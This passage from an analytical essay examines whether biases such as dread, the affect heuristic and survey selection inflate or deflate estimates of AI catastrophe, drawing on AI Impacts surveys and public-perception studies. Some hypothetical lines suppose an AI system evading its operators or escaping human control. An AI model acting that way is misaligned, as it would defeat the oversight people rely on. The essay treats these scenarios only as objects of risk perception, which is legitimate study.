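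Dietterich's objection is partly right about the question with five outcomes, for which respondents must assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. An unconditional estimate is the answer multiplied by the probability that such machines ever arrive. The survey's combined forecast gives a 50% chance that they arrive by 2047, so for a researcher who shares that forecast, the correction can at most halve the estimate, from 5% to 2.5%. The general version of the question does not require this assumption, and its median in 2023 was also 5%.

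Asking people for the probability of human extinction also makes extinction easier to imagine, which may make it seem more likely because of the availability heuristic. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace tells critics of the survey's framing that her team tests several wordings because it knows that answers are sensitive to them, and that the answers on extinction were similar across wordings. Half of the respondents also got questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

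The reply answers the charge that one loaded phrase produced the result. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich's more general complaint, because all four versions mention human extinction. If merely mentioning extinction raises people's estimates, it does so in every version, and comparing the versions cannot reveal the effect. A stronger test would ask a random subset of respondents to divide 100% among many possible futures, only one of which involves a catastrophe.

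Another worry is that people write 5% when they mean a much smaller chance, perhaps one in ten thousand, because they have no practice expressing chances that small. This would be a version of the flattening that made students overestimate botulism. The format did not stop people from choosing very low numbers, since a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and some respondents gave 0%. But some of the people who wrote 5% might have written much less if they had first seen the odds of familiar rare events.

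### A different question and a different answer

Critics of the AI Impacts figures often cite a survey that did not mention extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked them an open question about their concerns. Only 3% named existential risk (a danger to humanity's survival or long-term future) as their main concern. The result seems to conflict with a survey in which half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more.

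Researchers' answers about their main concern and about the probability of catastrophe don't conflict, because the two questions measure different things. A researcher who works on recommendation systems might be almost certain that fake video will damage elections within ten years, and also think there is a 10% chance that AI eventually leads to human extinction or something as bad. If asked for her main concern, she could reasonably write "misinformation", because it is near, she expects it to happen, and her own work contributes to it, while she thinks the catastrophe probably won't happen.

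The two percentages can also both be true of a whole population. If 51 of 100 researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 3 of the 100 name it as their main worry, then at least 48 of the 51 have a different main worry.

Respondents to the 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey gave a median probability of 10% to extinction or disempowerment, but more of them were concerned about false information, such as deepfakes, than about powerful AI with badly set goals. Of these respondents, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% thought so about the manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals.

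The answers to the open question are compatible with researchers sincerely believing their own estimates. A critic could argue otherwise, because a 10% chance of everyone dying amounts to some 800 million expected deaths, which anyone who took the figure seriously would surely put above misinformation. But people rarely rank their worries by expected deaths, and scope neglect would produce the same pattern in someone who sincerely thought the probability was 10%. The answers do suggest that catastrophe is not at the front of most researchers' minds. That counts somewhat against the idea that dread of it dominates their judgment, but they might still revise their estimates if they thought about it more.

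The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues also has weaknesses. AI Impacts points out that the survey had a response rate of 4%, that the team chose whom to invite without making the selection transparent, and that they apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is a competitor defending its own figures, but readers can check the response rates, and the O'Donovan survey's only advantage in the comparison is its larger size.

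### The researchers who did not reply

Even in the AI Impacts surveys, only a small minority responded, and worried people may have been more likely to take part. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) thought many researchers who see little danger had probably never opened the questionnaire.

Selection can distort such results enormously. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event on AI risk answered an adapted form of the general question, which the organisers asked before the event began. The mean answer was 50.5%, and the median lay between 40% and 60%. The wording and response format differed from the researchers' survey and two years had passed, so selection need not explain the whole difference. Still, going from the researchers' median of 5% to the audience's of about 50% multiplies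 the odds by 19, far more than any of the wording effects.

AI Impacts tries to prevent this by writing to every author individually and hiding the survey's subject. The 2023 invitation described the survey as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid respondents $50 each, sent reminders, and later looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Of those who saw the questions, only about 15% left without answering any. Those who left could have seen at most three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page.

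Dropouts therefore cannot have mattered much. Even if the missing 5% were the least concerned people of all, and another 5% who skipped the later question on extinction were the next least concerned, the true median would be the current 45th percentile, which is also 5%. Answers cluster on round numbers, which makes the median jump between survey rounds but also makes it hard to shift within one.

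The same arithmetic limits how far committed safety researchers, who are probably more likely to reply, could have shifted the result. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them, and many of those are presumably not safety researchers. Even if all of them gave the highest answers in the survey, removing them would again move the median only to the answer at about the 45th percentile of the original sample, which is still 5%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the subject, and among researchers in industry and in academia when AI Impacts looked at them separately.

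None of this measures the people who never opened the email, who are the large majority, but one can calculate how selective replies would affect the result. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply to the 2024 survey as everyone else. To make up 51% of the replies, they would need to be 34% of the people invited. If they were three times as likely to reply, they would need to be 26%. In both cases the median of everyone invited would lie between 1% and 10%, as long as the less worried researchers all replied at about the same rate. The published median of 10% would then be too high, but a sizeable minority of the field would still put the risk at 10% or more.

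Some of the selection that AI Impacts could measure runs in the opposite direction. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average person, but those who did reply gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so a fuller sample would have given slightly higher estimates. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the population. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that such surveys include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That would make the predicted arrival of powerful machines earlier, but it is not obvious whether it would raise or lower estimates of catastrophe.

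Grace argues that people used to assume nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously, and that the surveys disprove this. She does not claim that the estimates are accurate forecasts. The data support her argument even after allowing for heavy selection among respondents. They give much weaker support to any particular number, because the median depends on how the question is worded and on who replied, and each can change the odds by a factor of two or more.

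Smaller polls by news organisations add little to this. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk between 60% and 80%, others called it low, and others said nobody knows enough to estimate it. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Even if Cybernews had drawn them at random from the whole field, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. When people choose whether to answer a poll, the results can also be skewed by who responds, which the margin of error does not include.

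## Whether dread inflates estimates of AI catastrophe

Critics of high estimates often suppose that people dread AI, and that this dread leads them to state higher probabilities of catastrophe than the evidence warrants. The surveys of AI researchers cannot test either claim, because respondents did not rate AI on the dread scales. Studies of other groups have begun to collect such ratings, and they bear on both claims.

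### Where AI falls among other hazards

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* as the largest set of hazard ratings to date. The norms cover 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. In one group, 1,506 people each rated 100 of the items by how risky or safe they are. In a second group, 2,360 people each rated 20 items on nine seven-point scales, much like those of 1978.

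Averaged over raters, the dimension that combined dread and fatality had a correlation of 0.82 with riskiness. The expected second dimension, unknown risk, did not emerge clearly. The second dimension explained little more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth, and the scales for newness and for being unknown were at least as closely related to the first. With a thousand hazards instead of thirty, it is hard to separate how much people dread a hazard from how strange they find it.

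Hussain and colleagues repeatedly use AI as an example but do not discuss its ratings in their text. Those ratings could not settle much anyway, because the team finished collecting data on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and raters saw only a word or two for each hazard. One rater may have pictured a chess program and another a machine that takes over the world.

A later study, *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025), does place AI on both dimensions. In April 2025, 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, rated seven digital hazards, including phishing, malware, identity theft and generative AI. Only generative AI scored high on both dread and unknown risk, the combination that alarms people most according to the classic theory. Yet the workers rated it, along with internet browsing,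 as the least risky of the seven.

The result is less surprising given that dread was only moderate for all seven hazards and the questionnaire defined generative AI as software that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT as an example. A worker could rate such software as hard to control and exposure to it as widespread, which raises the dread score, without expecting it to do much harm. The workers were almost certainly not judging the risk of human extinction.

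Carbone and colleagues also compared individuals, which most of the older studies did not. For each of the seven hazards, people who gave it a higher dread score tended to call it riskier, while unknown risk was only weakly related to riskiness. So, at least among these workers, those who dreaded AI more tended to find it riskier, though they rated its riskiness rather than estimating probabilities.

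Nobody has comparable dread scores for the people whose estimates are in dispute. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) drew on the same research tradition and compared academic AI experts with the public on perceived risk, benefit and overall value, but not on dread.

### What alarming headlines change

Experiments can show more than correlations, but the closest ones available were designed to test a different question, whether talk about extinction distracts people from harms AI already does, as some critics say. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about existential threats from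 AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of outcome. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The last column adjusts for the 69 hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, some of which would look significant by chance.

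| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | no |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | no |
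| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | no |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | no |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | no |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | just short |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | no |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which did not recur in the larger third study. People in all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, takes this as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction draws funding and regulators' attention away from present harms.

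The first two rows matter most for the question of dread. Alarming headlines raised people's sense that AI could cause a catastrophe by an average of about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Their effect on AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm also suggests that dread may have played a part. If the headlines made AI feel worse in general, as the affect heuristic implies, ratings of every harm should have risen, whereas if they only informed people about existential threats, ratings of other harms should not have changed. Ratings of other harms did rise in the first study, but that rise was not significant in the third, and a reader might reasonably infer that a system able to cause a catastrophe could also cause lesser harm.

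It is hard to say how much this would change a probability, because the points on the scale have no fixed meaning. On the generous assumption that each step on the five-point scale stood for a tenfold increase in the odds, a shift of 0.28 would multiply the odds by 10 to the power 0.28, or about 1.9. Removing an effect of that size would lower an estimate of 10% to 5.5%. If each step only doubled the odds, the factor would be 1.2 and the estimate would fall to 8.4%. Either correction is smaller than the one for the students' error about tornadoes in the 1978 study. But five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news and films, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated exposure add up or wear off.

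The capability question was also a poor measure of probability. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem, and someone can be sure that AI could cause a problem without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi saw that the item mixed different judgments, so they split it up in the later studies. But the effects they report for existential harm are all on the capability question. They also measured feelings toward AI in the second study, but their analysis in the article centres on capability, likelihood and impact, so it doesn't show whether the headlines worked by frightening people.

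### Whether the dread or the belief came first

The bigger difficulty is that the dread scale mostly measures beliefs about a hazard rather than feelings. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority, adds to the usual dread qualities whether a hazard is hard to reduce, unfair in whom it harms and dangerous to future generations. Fear is the only feeling on its list, and nearly all the other qualities would apply to an AI that escaped human control and killed everyone.

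Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely will get a high dread score even if she is calm. The scale that Carbone and colleagues used averages five items: whether the harm is controllable, how many people are exposed, whether the consequences are fatal, whether people accept the risk voluntarily, and whether the risk is common or terrifying. Suppose two workers are equally frightened and both answer 4 out of 7 on terror. The first expects AI to run out of control and gives a 7 on each of the other four items, for a dread score of 6.4. The second thinks AI is harmless and gives a 2 on each, for a score of 2.4.

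Dread and stated probability would be correlated if dread inflated estimates, but also if it had no effect on them and people were simply frightened by what they already believed. Suppose that in each of two populations, half the people are frightened of AI and put the chance of catastrophe at 14%, while the calm half say 5%. In the first, everybody has the same evidence, and fear has tripled the odds of the frightened half. In the second, the frightened half have read good arguments that tripled their odds, and the conclusion frightened them. A survey would produce identical figures for both. Correcting 14% to 5% would be right in the first population, but in the second it would remove the effect of the arguments.

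Controlling for dread in a statistical model does not help, since the control would remove the belief along with the feeling. The direction of causation is also unsettled for older technologies. *Searching for New Directions for Energy Policy* tested three rival causal models of risk perception, attitude and behaviour for nuclear energy. The 1978 study of causes of death avoided the problem because its questions had right answers, which questions about an AI catastrophe lack.

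The remaining step is to change people's feelings without changing their evidence. The headlines did not do this, because a headline about an existential threat may both frighten readers and tell them that well-informed people are worried, which is a reason to raise one's estimate a little. A better experiment would frighten some participants with material unrelated to AI, such as a film about sharks, then ask everyone for the probability of a defined catastrophe. Any difference between the groups would be bias, because the film provides no evidence about AI.

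There is also some reason to doubt that dread affects probability estimates at all. In *Consequences of perceived risk*, Sjöberg (1999) found that people's ratings of how risky something is depend mostly on how probable they think the harm is, while their demand for reducing the risk depends on how severe the harm would be. People rated catching a cold as at least as risky as getting AIDS, presumably because colds are much more common. Home insurance customers showed the same pattern. If it holds for AI, the severity of a catastrophe should increase people's demand for regulation much more than their probability estimates. Passionate calls for action may therefore not be evidence that fear has inflated the estimates behind them.

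### Why people may neglect a catastrophe that has never happened

Another line of research predicts that people will underrate catastrophes like this one. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues that people misjudge and mismanage very rare catastrophes because they cannot learn from repeated failures, as societies can when people overuse a shared resource (the tragedy of the commons). He points to the unavailability heuristic, where people dismiss what they cannot recall, and to mass numbing, a close relative of scope neglect. His third cause, underdeterrence, concerns incentives and has no direct bearing on probability. On his account, the public often worries more than experts do about dangers it has experienced, and less than experts do about dangers nobody has experienced.

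The affect heuristic can also explain why people might underestimate the risk. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) argues that people judge danger by emotional memory, and that they ignore the end of civilisation because nobody has an emotional memory of it. Critics of high estimates and critics of complacency therefore appeal to the same mechanism, but disagree about whether AI arouses dread.

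Unlike numbing, unavailability would be a reason to raise probability estimates, because it leads people to leave out ways in which the event could occur. Someone numb to the difference between a thousand deaths and eight billion will put too little effort into preventing the larger disaster, but may still estimate its likelihood well. Hoes and Gilardi's participants may have shown this kind of numbness. They rated the impact of existential harms, if they came about, as roughly equal to that of immediate harms such as bias and job losses. The rating scale stopped at 10, which could have produced the same result by leaving no room for anything worse. Neither explanation would be a reason to raise anyone's probability estimate.

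Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that try to engage the public on AI, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They say that people avoid thinking about death, see no connection between such warnings and their own lives, and underestimate exponential growth. The first two explain why people avoid the subject, while the third could directly distort an estimate of the risk. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but someone who expects the first year's gain to repeat each year will predict elevenfold growth. If AI progress were in fact exponential, anyone who made this mistake would think dangerous systems much further off than they are.

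Whether people are likely to overestimate or underestimate a risk depends on whether they can picture it. Overestimation is a danger with risks that are "rare but evocative" (Keller 2016, *Assessing Risk in the Absence of Quantifiability*). Only some AI catastrophe scenarios fit that description. A machine that turns on its makers is a familiar image from films, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that talking about AI as if it were a person makes such scenarios more vivid, an effect it describes as still needing testing. A slow transfer of decisions to automated systems, until people can no longer take them back, is much harder to picture. The same person may well overestimate the risk of the first scenario and underestimate the risk of the second. Surveys of AI researchers put both under a single heading, so the two errors could offset each other within one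 answer.

A vivid incident would change the balance by giving people new evidence as well as a memorable image. If an AI system evaded its operators and did serious damage, the event might justify doubling the odds people assign to a later catastrophe. If they raised those odds sixfold, only the excess factor of three would be bias. Conversely, in quiet years people may treat the absence of incidents as strong evidence of safety when it is only mild evidence.

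### The public, AI researchers and safety researchers

Members of the public mostly meet the idea of AI catastrophe in news and fiction, and few have worked through the arguments, so we would expect them to neglect the risk between scares and raise their estimates sharply after a vivid event. Hoes and Gilardi's results fit this reasonably well. Participants rated existential harms well below immediate ones, but those ratings were easy to nudge upwards. The results would also fit a public that is judging sensibly, since immediate harms have already happened and the likelihood question covered only the next ten years. All three experiments date from the first half of 2024, so they cannot show how people respond to later events.

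AI researchers know the technology, but they may not have thought about how it could end in disaster, and their work gives them no experience of one. Their estimates therefore seem more likely to be biased by the difficulty of imagining a catastrophe than by dread. The wording effect in the 2023 survey fits either explanation, but few of these researchers name existential risk as their main concern, which dread does not explain well.

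The dread explanation is most plausible for safety researchers. They spend their days constructing scenarios of catastrophe, often in detail, and the availability heuristic could make those scenarios seem likelier than they are. For the same reason, they are the people least likely to neglect the risk. The gap between their estimates and everyone else's is compatible both with the explanation Wiener would give, that other people neglect the risk, and with a critic's, that the researchers are preoccupied with it.

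Tracking safety researchers' fear alongside their estimates over time would be better evidence of whether dread inflates the estimates. Fear of a hazard tends to fade when a person works near it for years without harm. If researchers grew calmer but their estimates stayed the same, dread would be very unlikely to be inflating them. If the estimates fell along with the fear, and no new evidence explained the drop, critics who blame dread would have a case.

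## Expecting extreme benefit and extreme harm at once

If high estimates of AI catastrophe came from a bad feeling about AI, the people who give them should also expect little good from it. The affect heuristic predicts this in addition to the effect of dread, and this prediction is easier to test because many surveys ask about both benefits and harms. Many AI researchers give a real chance to both an extremely good future and an extremely bad one. How much that counts against this explanation depends on what the original experiments showed and how the surveys asked their questions.

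### How one feeling can shape two judgments

Riskier things tend to be more useful, but people tend to judge them as less useful. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports that people tend to rate smoking and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021) recounts that this pattern puzzled researchers for a long time. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) traced it to a person's overall liking or dislike of the activity.

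Ratings of risk and benefit could be negatively related even if feelings such as liking played no part. Someone asked how risky cars are might reason that they kill many people but are also very useful, decide that on the whole they are not so bad, and give a low risk rating. That person would have rated cars overall instead of rating their risk.

Finucane and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by making some people answer quickly. Weighing pros and cons takes longer than consulting a feeling, so if feeling is responsible, the negative relation should be stronger under time pressure. They had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate 23 activities and technologies, from roller blades to nuclear power plants, once for risk and once for benefit. About half of the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a clock on the screen. The correlations between risk and benefit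 were as follows.

| How the correlation is calculated | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Across hazards, from the group's average ratings | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Across hazards, within one person (average) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across people, for one hazard (average) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The differences in all three rows were in the predicted direction, though the study was small and the middle row's difference was only borderline significant. The manipulation was also mild, since the unhurried students chose to spend about 5.5 seconds per rating, against 4.4 for the hurried ones.

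The bottom row is relevant to AI because it shows whether people who see more benefit in a hazard also see less risk in it. Unhurried students showed this tendency only weakly, with a correlation of −0.12, which accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. Among hurried students the correlation was −0.37, which accounts for about 14%. For nuclear power plants, the correlations were −0.07 for unhurried students and −0.30 for hurried ones. The famous correlations of −0.75 and −0.80 come from averages and, as Sjöberg's objection to the psychometric model would suggest, explain little about why one person worries more than another.

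A second experiment gave stronger evidence that feeling influences judgments of risk and benefit. Finucane and colleagues gave people information designed to improve or worsen their overall impression of a technology, then measured both judgments. The technologies included nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives (Slovic 2009, *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making*). Telling people that a technology has great benefits made them judge its risks as lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks, and telling them that its risks are high made them judge its benefits as lower. The relation in the original data was strong but imprecisely estimated, at −0.74 with an interval from −0.92 to −0.30. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two larger studies that replicated it across three technologies with a stricter analysis.

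### Dividing 100% among five futures

Applied to AI, the heuristic predicts that few people will expect both great good and great harm from the technology. In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence: extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The answers can be used to identify those few.

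In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Overall, 64% of respondents gave both extremes a nonzero probability.

These figures are consistent with the affect heuristic, which predicts only that optimists will give lower estimates of harm than other people do. Among net optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, compared with nearly 80% of everyone else. The second figure follows from the share among all respondents, which was 58%. Net optimists were 68% of respondents, so the net optimists who gave at least 5% made up about 33 in every 100 respondents. The other 25 must come from the 32 in every 100 who were not net optimists.

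Some of this gap is there by definition, since extremely bad outcomes count towards the total that makes someone a pessimist. The response format adds to it, because the answers must sum to 100%. Suppose a researcher assigns 10%, 30%, 30%, 20% and 10% to the five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. She then reads about a medical breakthrough and raises "extremely good" to 50%. She has read nothing new about the dangers, so she shrinks the other four figures in proportion, and "extremely bad" falls from 10% to 5.6%. Her answers now show more hope and less fear, as the affect heuristic predicts, but she has not changed her mind about how likely an extremely bad outcome is relative to any of the three middle outcomes.

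The size of this effect is easy to work out for an idealised case. Let respondents' answers for each of the five outcomes have the same variance σ², and let any two have the same correlation ρ. The total is always 100%, so its variance is zero:

5σ² + 20ρσ² = 0, and therefore ρ = −1/4.

In such a survey, any two outcomes would have a correlation of −0.25 even if feelings played no part. The total for the two good outcomes would have a correlation of −0.67 with the total for the two bad ones. Real answers are not this regular, but a negative correlation of similar size in the survey would not be evidence for the heuristic.

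Ratios avoid the problem. In the example, the researcher's figures for "extremely bad" and "neutral" were 10 and 30 before she read the news and 5.6 and 16.7 afterwards, a ratio of one to three both times. If the affect heuristic were at work, people with a high ratio of "extremely good" to "neutral" would tend to have a low ratio of "extremely bad" to "neutral". Checking this requires each respondent's five numbers, because the published percentages of optimists and pessimists are not enough.

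The format seems to lower the most worried answers too. The mean for "extremely bad" in 2023 was 9%, against 16.2% on the general version of the direct question, although the median was 5% for both. If anything, the five-outcome question should give the higher figure, because it assumes high-level machine intelligence arrives. A likely reason is that someone who answers 60% when asked for a single number will, when given five outcomes, put some of that probability under "on balance bad" and leave some for the other three.

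### Asking about risk and benefit separately

Some surveys can't show that a respondent expects both great benefit and great harm from AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, uses a seven-point scale from "risks definitely outweigh the benefits" to "benefits definitely outweigh the risks". A respondent who expects AI to cure most cancers and also fears that it could end civilisation might well choose 4, the midpoint, and so might one who thinks it will change very little. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, asks four questions about AI's benefits and another four about its risks, including existential threats to humanity, so a respondent can score high on both.

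Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) also asked about risk and benefit separately in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They had 1,100 members of the German public each rate a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, judging likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The same team put the statements to 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, for *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*.

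Among the public, people whose average risk ratings were higher tended to give lower benefit ratings, with a correlation of −0.64. Among the experts, the correlation was −0.30. Risk ratings therefore account for about 41% of the variation in benefit ratings among the public and about 9% among the experts. The expert sample is small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the interval for the public (−0.67 to −0.60) does not overlap the interval for the experts (−0.45 to −0.12). The pattern that the affect heuristic predicts is thus strong in the public and weak in people who study AI. Brauner and colleagues suspect that people align their views of risk and benefit to avoid the discomfort of mixed feelings, but they also think it entirely plausible for someone to see a development as both very beneficial and very risky.

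The draw of statements could also produce a negative correlation in these data. Each person's average depends on which 15 statements they drew, and someone who drew mostly grim ones would report high risk and low benefit whatever their feelings about AI. But the draw worked the same way for both groups, so it doesn't explain why the correlation was so much weaker among experts.

Brauner and colleagues also found a negative correlation, of −0.52, between the average risk and average benefit of the 71 statements, but they warn that this one could be an artefact known as Berkson's paradox. If the people compiling a list include developments notable for their risk or their benefit and omit those notable for neither, the less risky items on the list will tend to be the beneficial ones, even if risk and benefit are unrelated across all developments.

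Members of the public also answered quickly. The median respondent finished the questionnaire in 9.8 minutes, including 75 ratings and some questions about themselves. That is less than eight seconds per rating, close to the pace of the Australian students. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they captured quick, heuristic reactions. But the experts were just as fast (9.5 minutes), so haste alone does not explain such a close link between ratings of risk and benefit.

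The ratings of individual statements show how loosely people used the scales, which run from −100 to +100.

| "In 10 years, AI…" | Experts: likelihood | Experts: risk | Experts: benefit | Public: likelihood | Public: risk | Public: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | +31 | −76 | −20 | +42 | −29 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +44 | −33 | +18 | +57 | −24 |
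| can recreate itself | +12 | +60 | +19 | +21 | +52 | −13 |
| can optimise itself | +58 | +30 | +58 | +45 | +43 | +12 |
| independently writes scientific articles | +19 | +42 | −20 | +44 | +34 | +9 |

The experts rated AI that destroys humanity as less risky than AI that writes scientific articles. Presumably they gave it a lower risk rating because they thought it unlikely, so that "risk" meant something like expected harm. The public rated AI that produces valuable works of art as more useless (−38) than AI that destroys humanity. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, object that general risk ratings do not reveal what people had in mind, and these results support this objection. None of the ratings is a probability, and a correlation among them is only indirect evidence about estimates of catastrophe.

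The rows on AI that optimises or recreates itself are more informative, because many safety researchers worry about these abilities. The experts rated each ability as both risky and beneficial. The public rated them about as risky on average, but saw little benefit in AI that optimises itself and none in AI that recreates itself.

### Why someone might expect both

A person who thinks advanced AI will be enormously powerful has reason to consider both extreme benefit and extreme harm more likely. A machine that could cure most diseases could probably also design new ones, and someone who doubts it could do either will put most of the 100% on the middle outcomes. The German data lend this view a little support. Members of the public who thought the statements more likely to come true tended to rate both risk (a correlation of 0.21) and benefit (0.14) higher. But people who tick the upper end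 of every scale would produce the same result. Experts who thought the developments more likely to happen tended to rate benefit higher (0.40), but the correlation with risk (0.14) was small enough to be chance.

No explanation neatly fits how the AI Impacts figures changed over time. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023, while the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%. If a single feeling about AI drove both answers, the "extremely bad" median should have risen as the other fell. If belief in AI's power drove both, the two medians should have fallen together. The averages did move away from the extremes between 2022 and 2023, with the mean for "extremely bad" falling from 14% to 9%, in a year when ChatGPT came out and the surveyed researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer. All of these changes are weak evidence,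 since the medians tend to fall on round numbers and each survey sampled different authors.

Ambivalence could also produce two-sided answers. Finucane and colleagues propose that people consult a pool of positive and negative associations, which allows for mixed feelings. Yet if people reduce the pool to one overall impression, someone with strong feelings both ways should give moderate ratings of both risk and benefit. High ratings of both suggest that the person has kept the two apart. Kieslich and colleagues found that people can do this when a survey lets them explain their views. They asked 488 Germans to describe the risks and benefits of using AI for legal advice and for settling disputes, and to explain how they weighed them. The respondents named a wide variety of both, and many made fairly complex trade-offs. These uses of AI are very different from human extinction, but the result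 counts against the idea that the public can hold only one attitude to AI at a time.

Hedging probably explains some of the researchers' answers that give probability to both extremes, since an optimist may write 5% to mean "I can't rule this out". Having a separate box for each outcome also encourages respondents to enter a number in each. But more than a third gave no probability to at least one extreme, so they did not feel obliged to fill every box. Hedging is also a poor explanation for the 38% who gave 10% or more to extremely bad outcomes in 2023, or for the median of 10% on the direct question in 2024.

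Hedging and the response format probably explain many of the answers near 5%, and belief in AI's power probably explains many of the answers that give high probabilities to both extreme benefit and extreme harm. Nobody has measured how many answers each explanation accounts for.

### How far this answers the charge of bias

Two-sided answers weaken one popular explanation of worry about AI, that the worried simply dislike it. In 2023, 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. More than half of them, about 33% of all researchers, were net optimists, meaning they expected AI to do more good than harm. A general aversion to AI cannot be the reason for these optimists' estimates.

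Researchers who expect both extreme benefit and extreme harm may still be biased, though, because one bias can inflate both estimates. Suppose a researcher's evidence supports probabilities of 5%, 35%, 40%, 15% and 5% for five outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Excitement about AI's power makes both extremes seem three times as likely relative to the rest. Her estimates, rescaled to total 100%, become roughly 12.5%, 29%, 33%, 12.5% and 12.5%. She still thinks good outcomes are more likely than bad ones, and she looks balanced, but her estimate of an extremely bad outcome is two and a half times what her evidence supports. People who suspect researchers of overrating their own field can point to this kind of error, and asking researchers about benefits will not expose it.

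The affect heuristic, if it operates on AI researchers, may push most of their estimates down. Two thirds of those surveyed were net optimists, and people who like a technology tend to underrate its risks. If liking AI halved an optimist's odds of an extremely bad outcome, a stated 5% (odds of 1:19) should be about 9.5% (2:19). This assumes that expecting good outcomes reflects a warm feeling, which the survey did not measure. Some optimists may have reached their view by argument, without being particularly fond of AI. The same reasoning applies to company leaders who promise great benefits from AI while warning that it could end in disaster.

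For the public, the heuristic suggests the opposite bias. The German respondents rated the 71 developments negatively overall, with an average value of −20, and their ratings of risk and benefit were closely correlated. Their dislike could well be making the developments seem more dangerous to them. The academic experts' average was −4, close to neutral, so the heuristic gives little reason to adjust their estimates in either direction.

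## Whether familiarity with AI lowers estimates of its danger

The academic experts in Germany thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity within ten years. One explanation is that they know the technology better, and Hilliard and colleagues rely on it when they trace public fear of AI mainly to ignorance. Another is that people who work with something every day stop noticing its dangers. Both explanations treat familiarity with AI as a single thing, but there are at least three kinds, and each should affect people's estimates differently.

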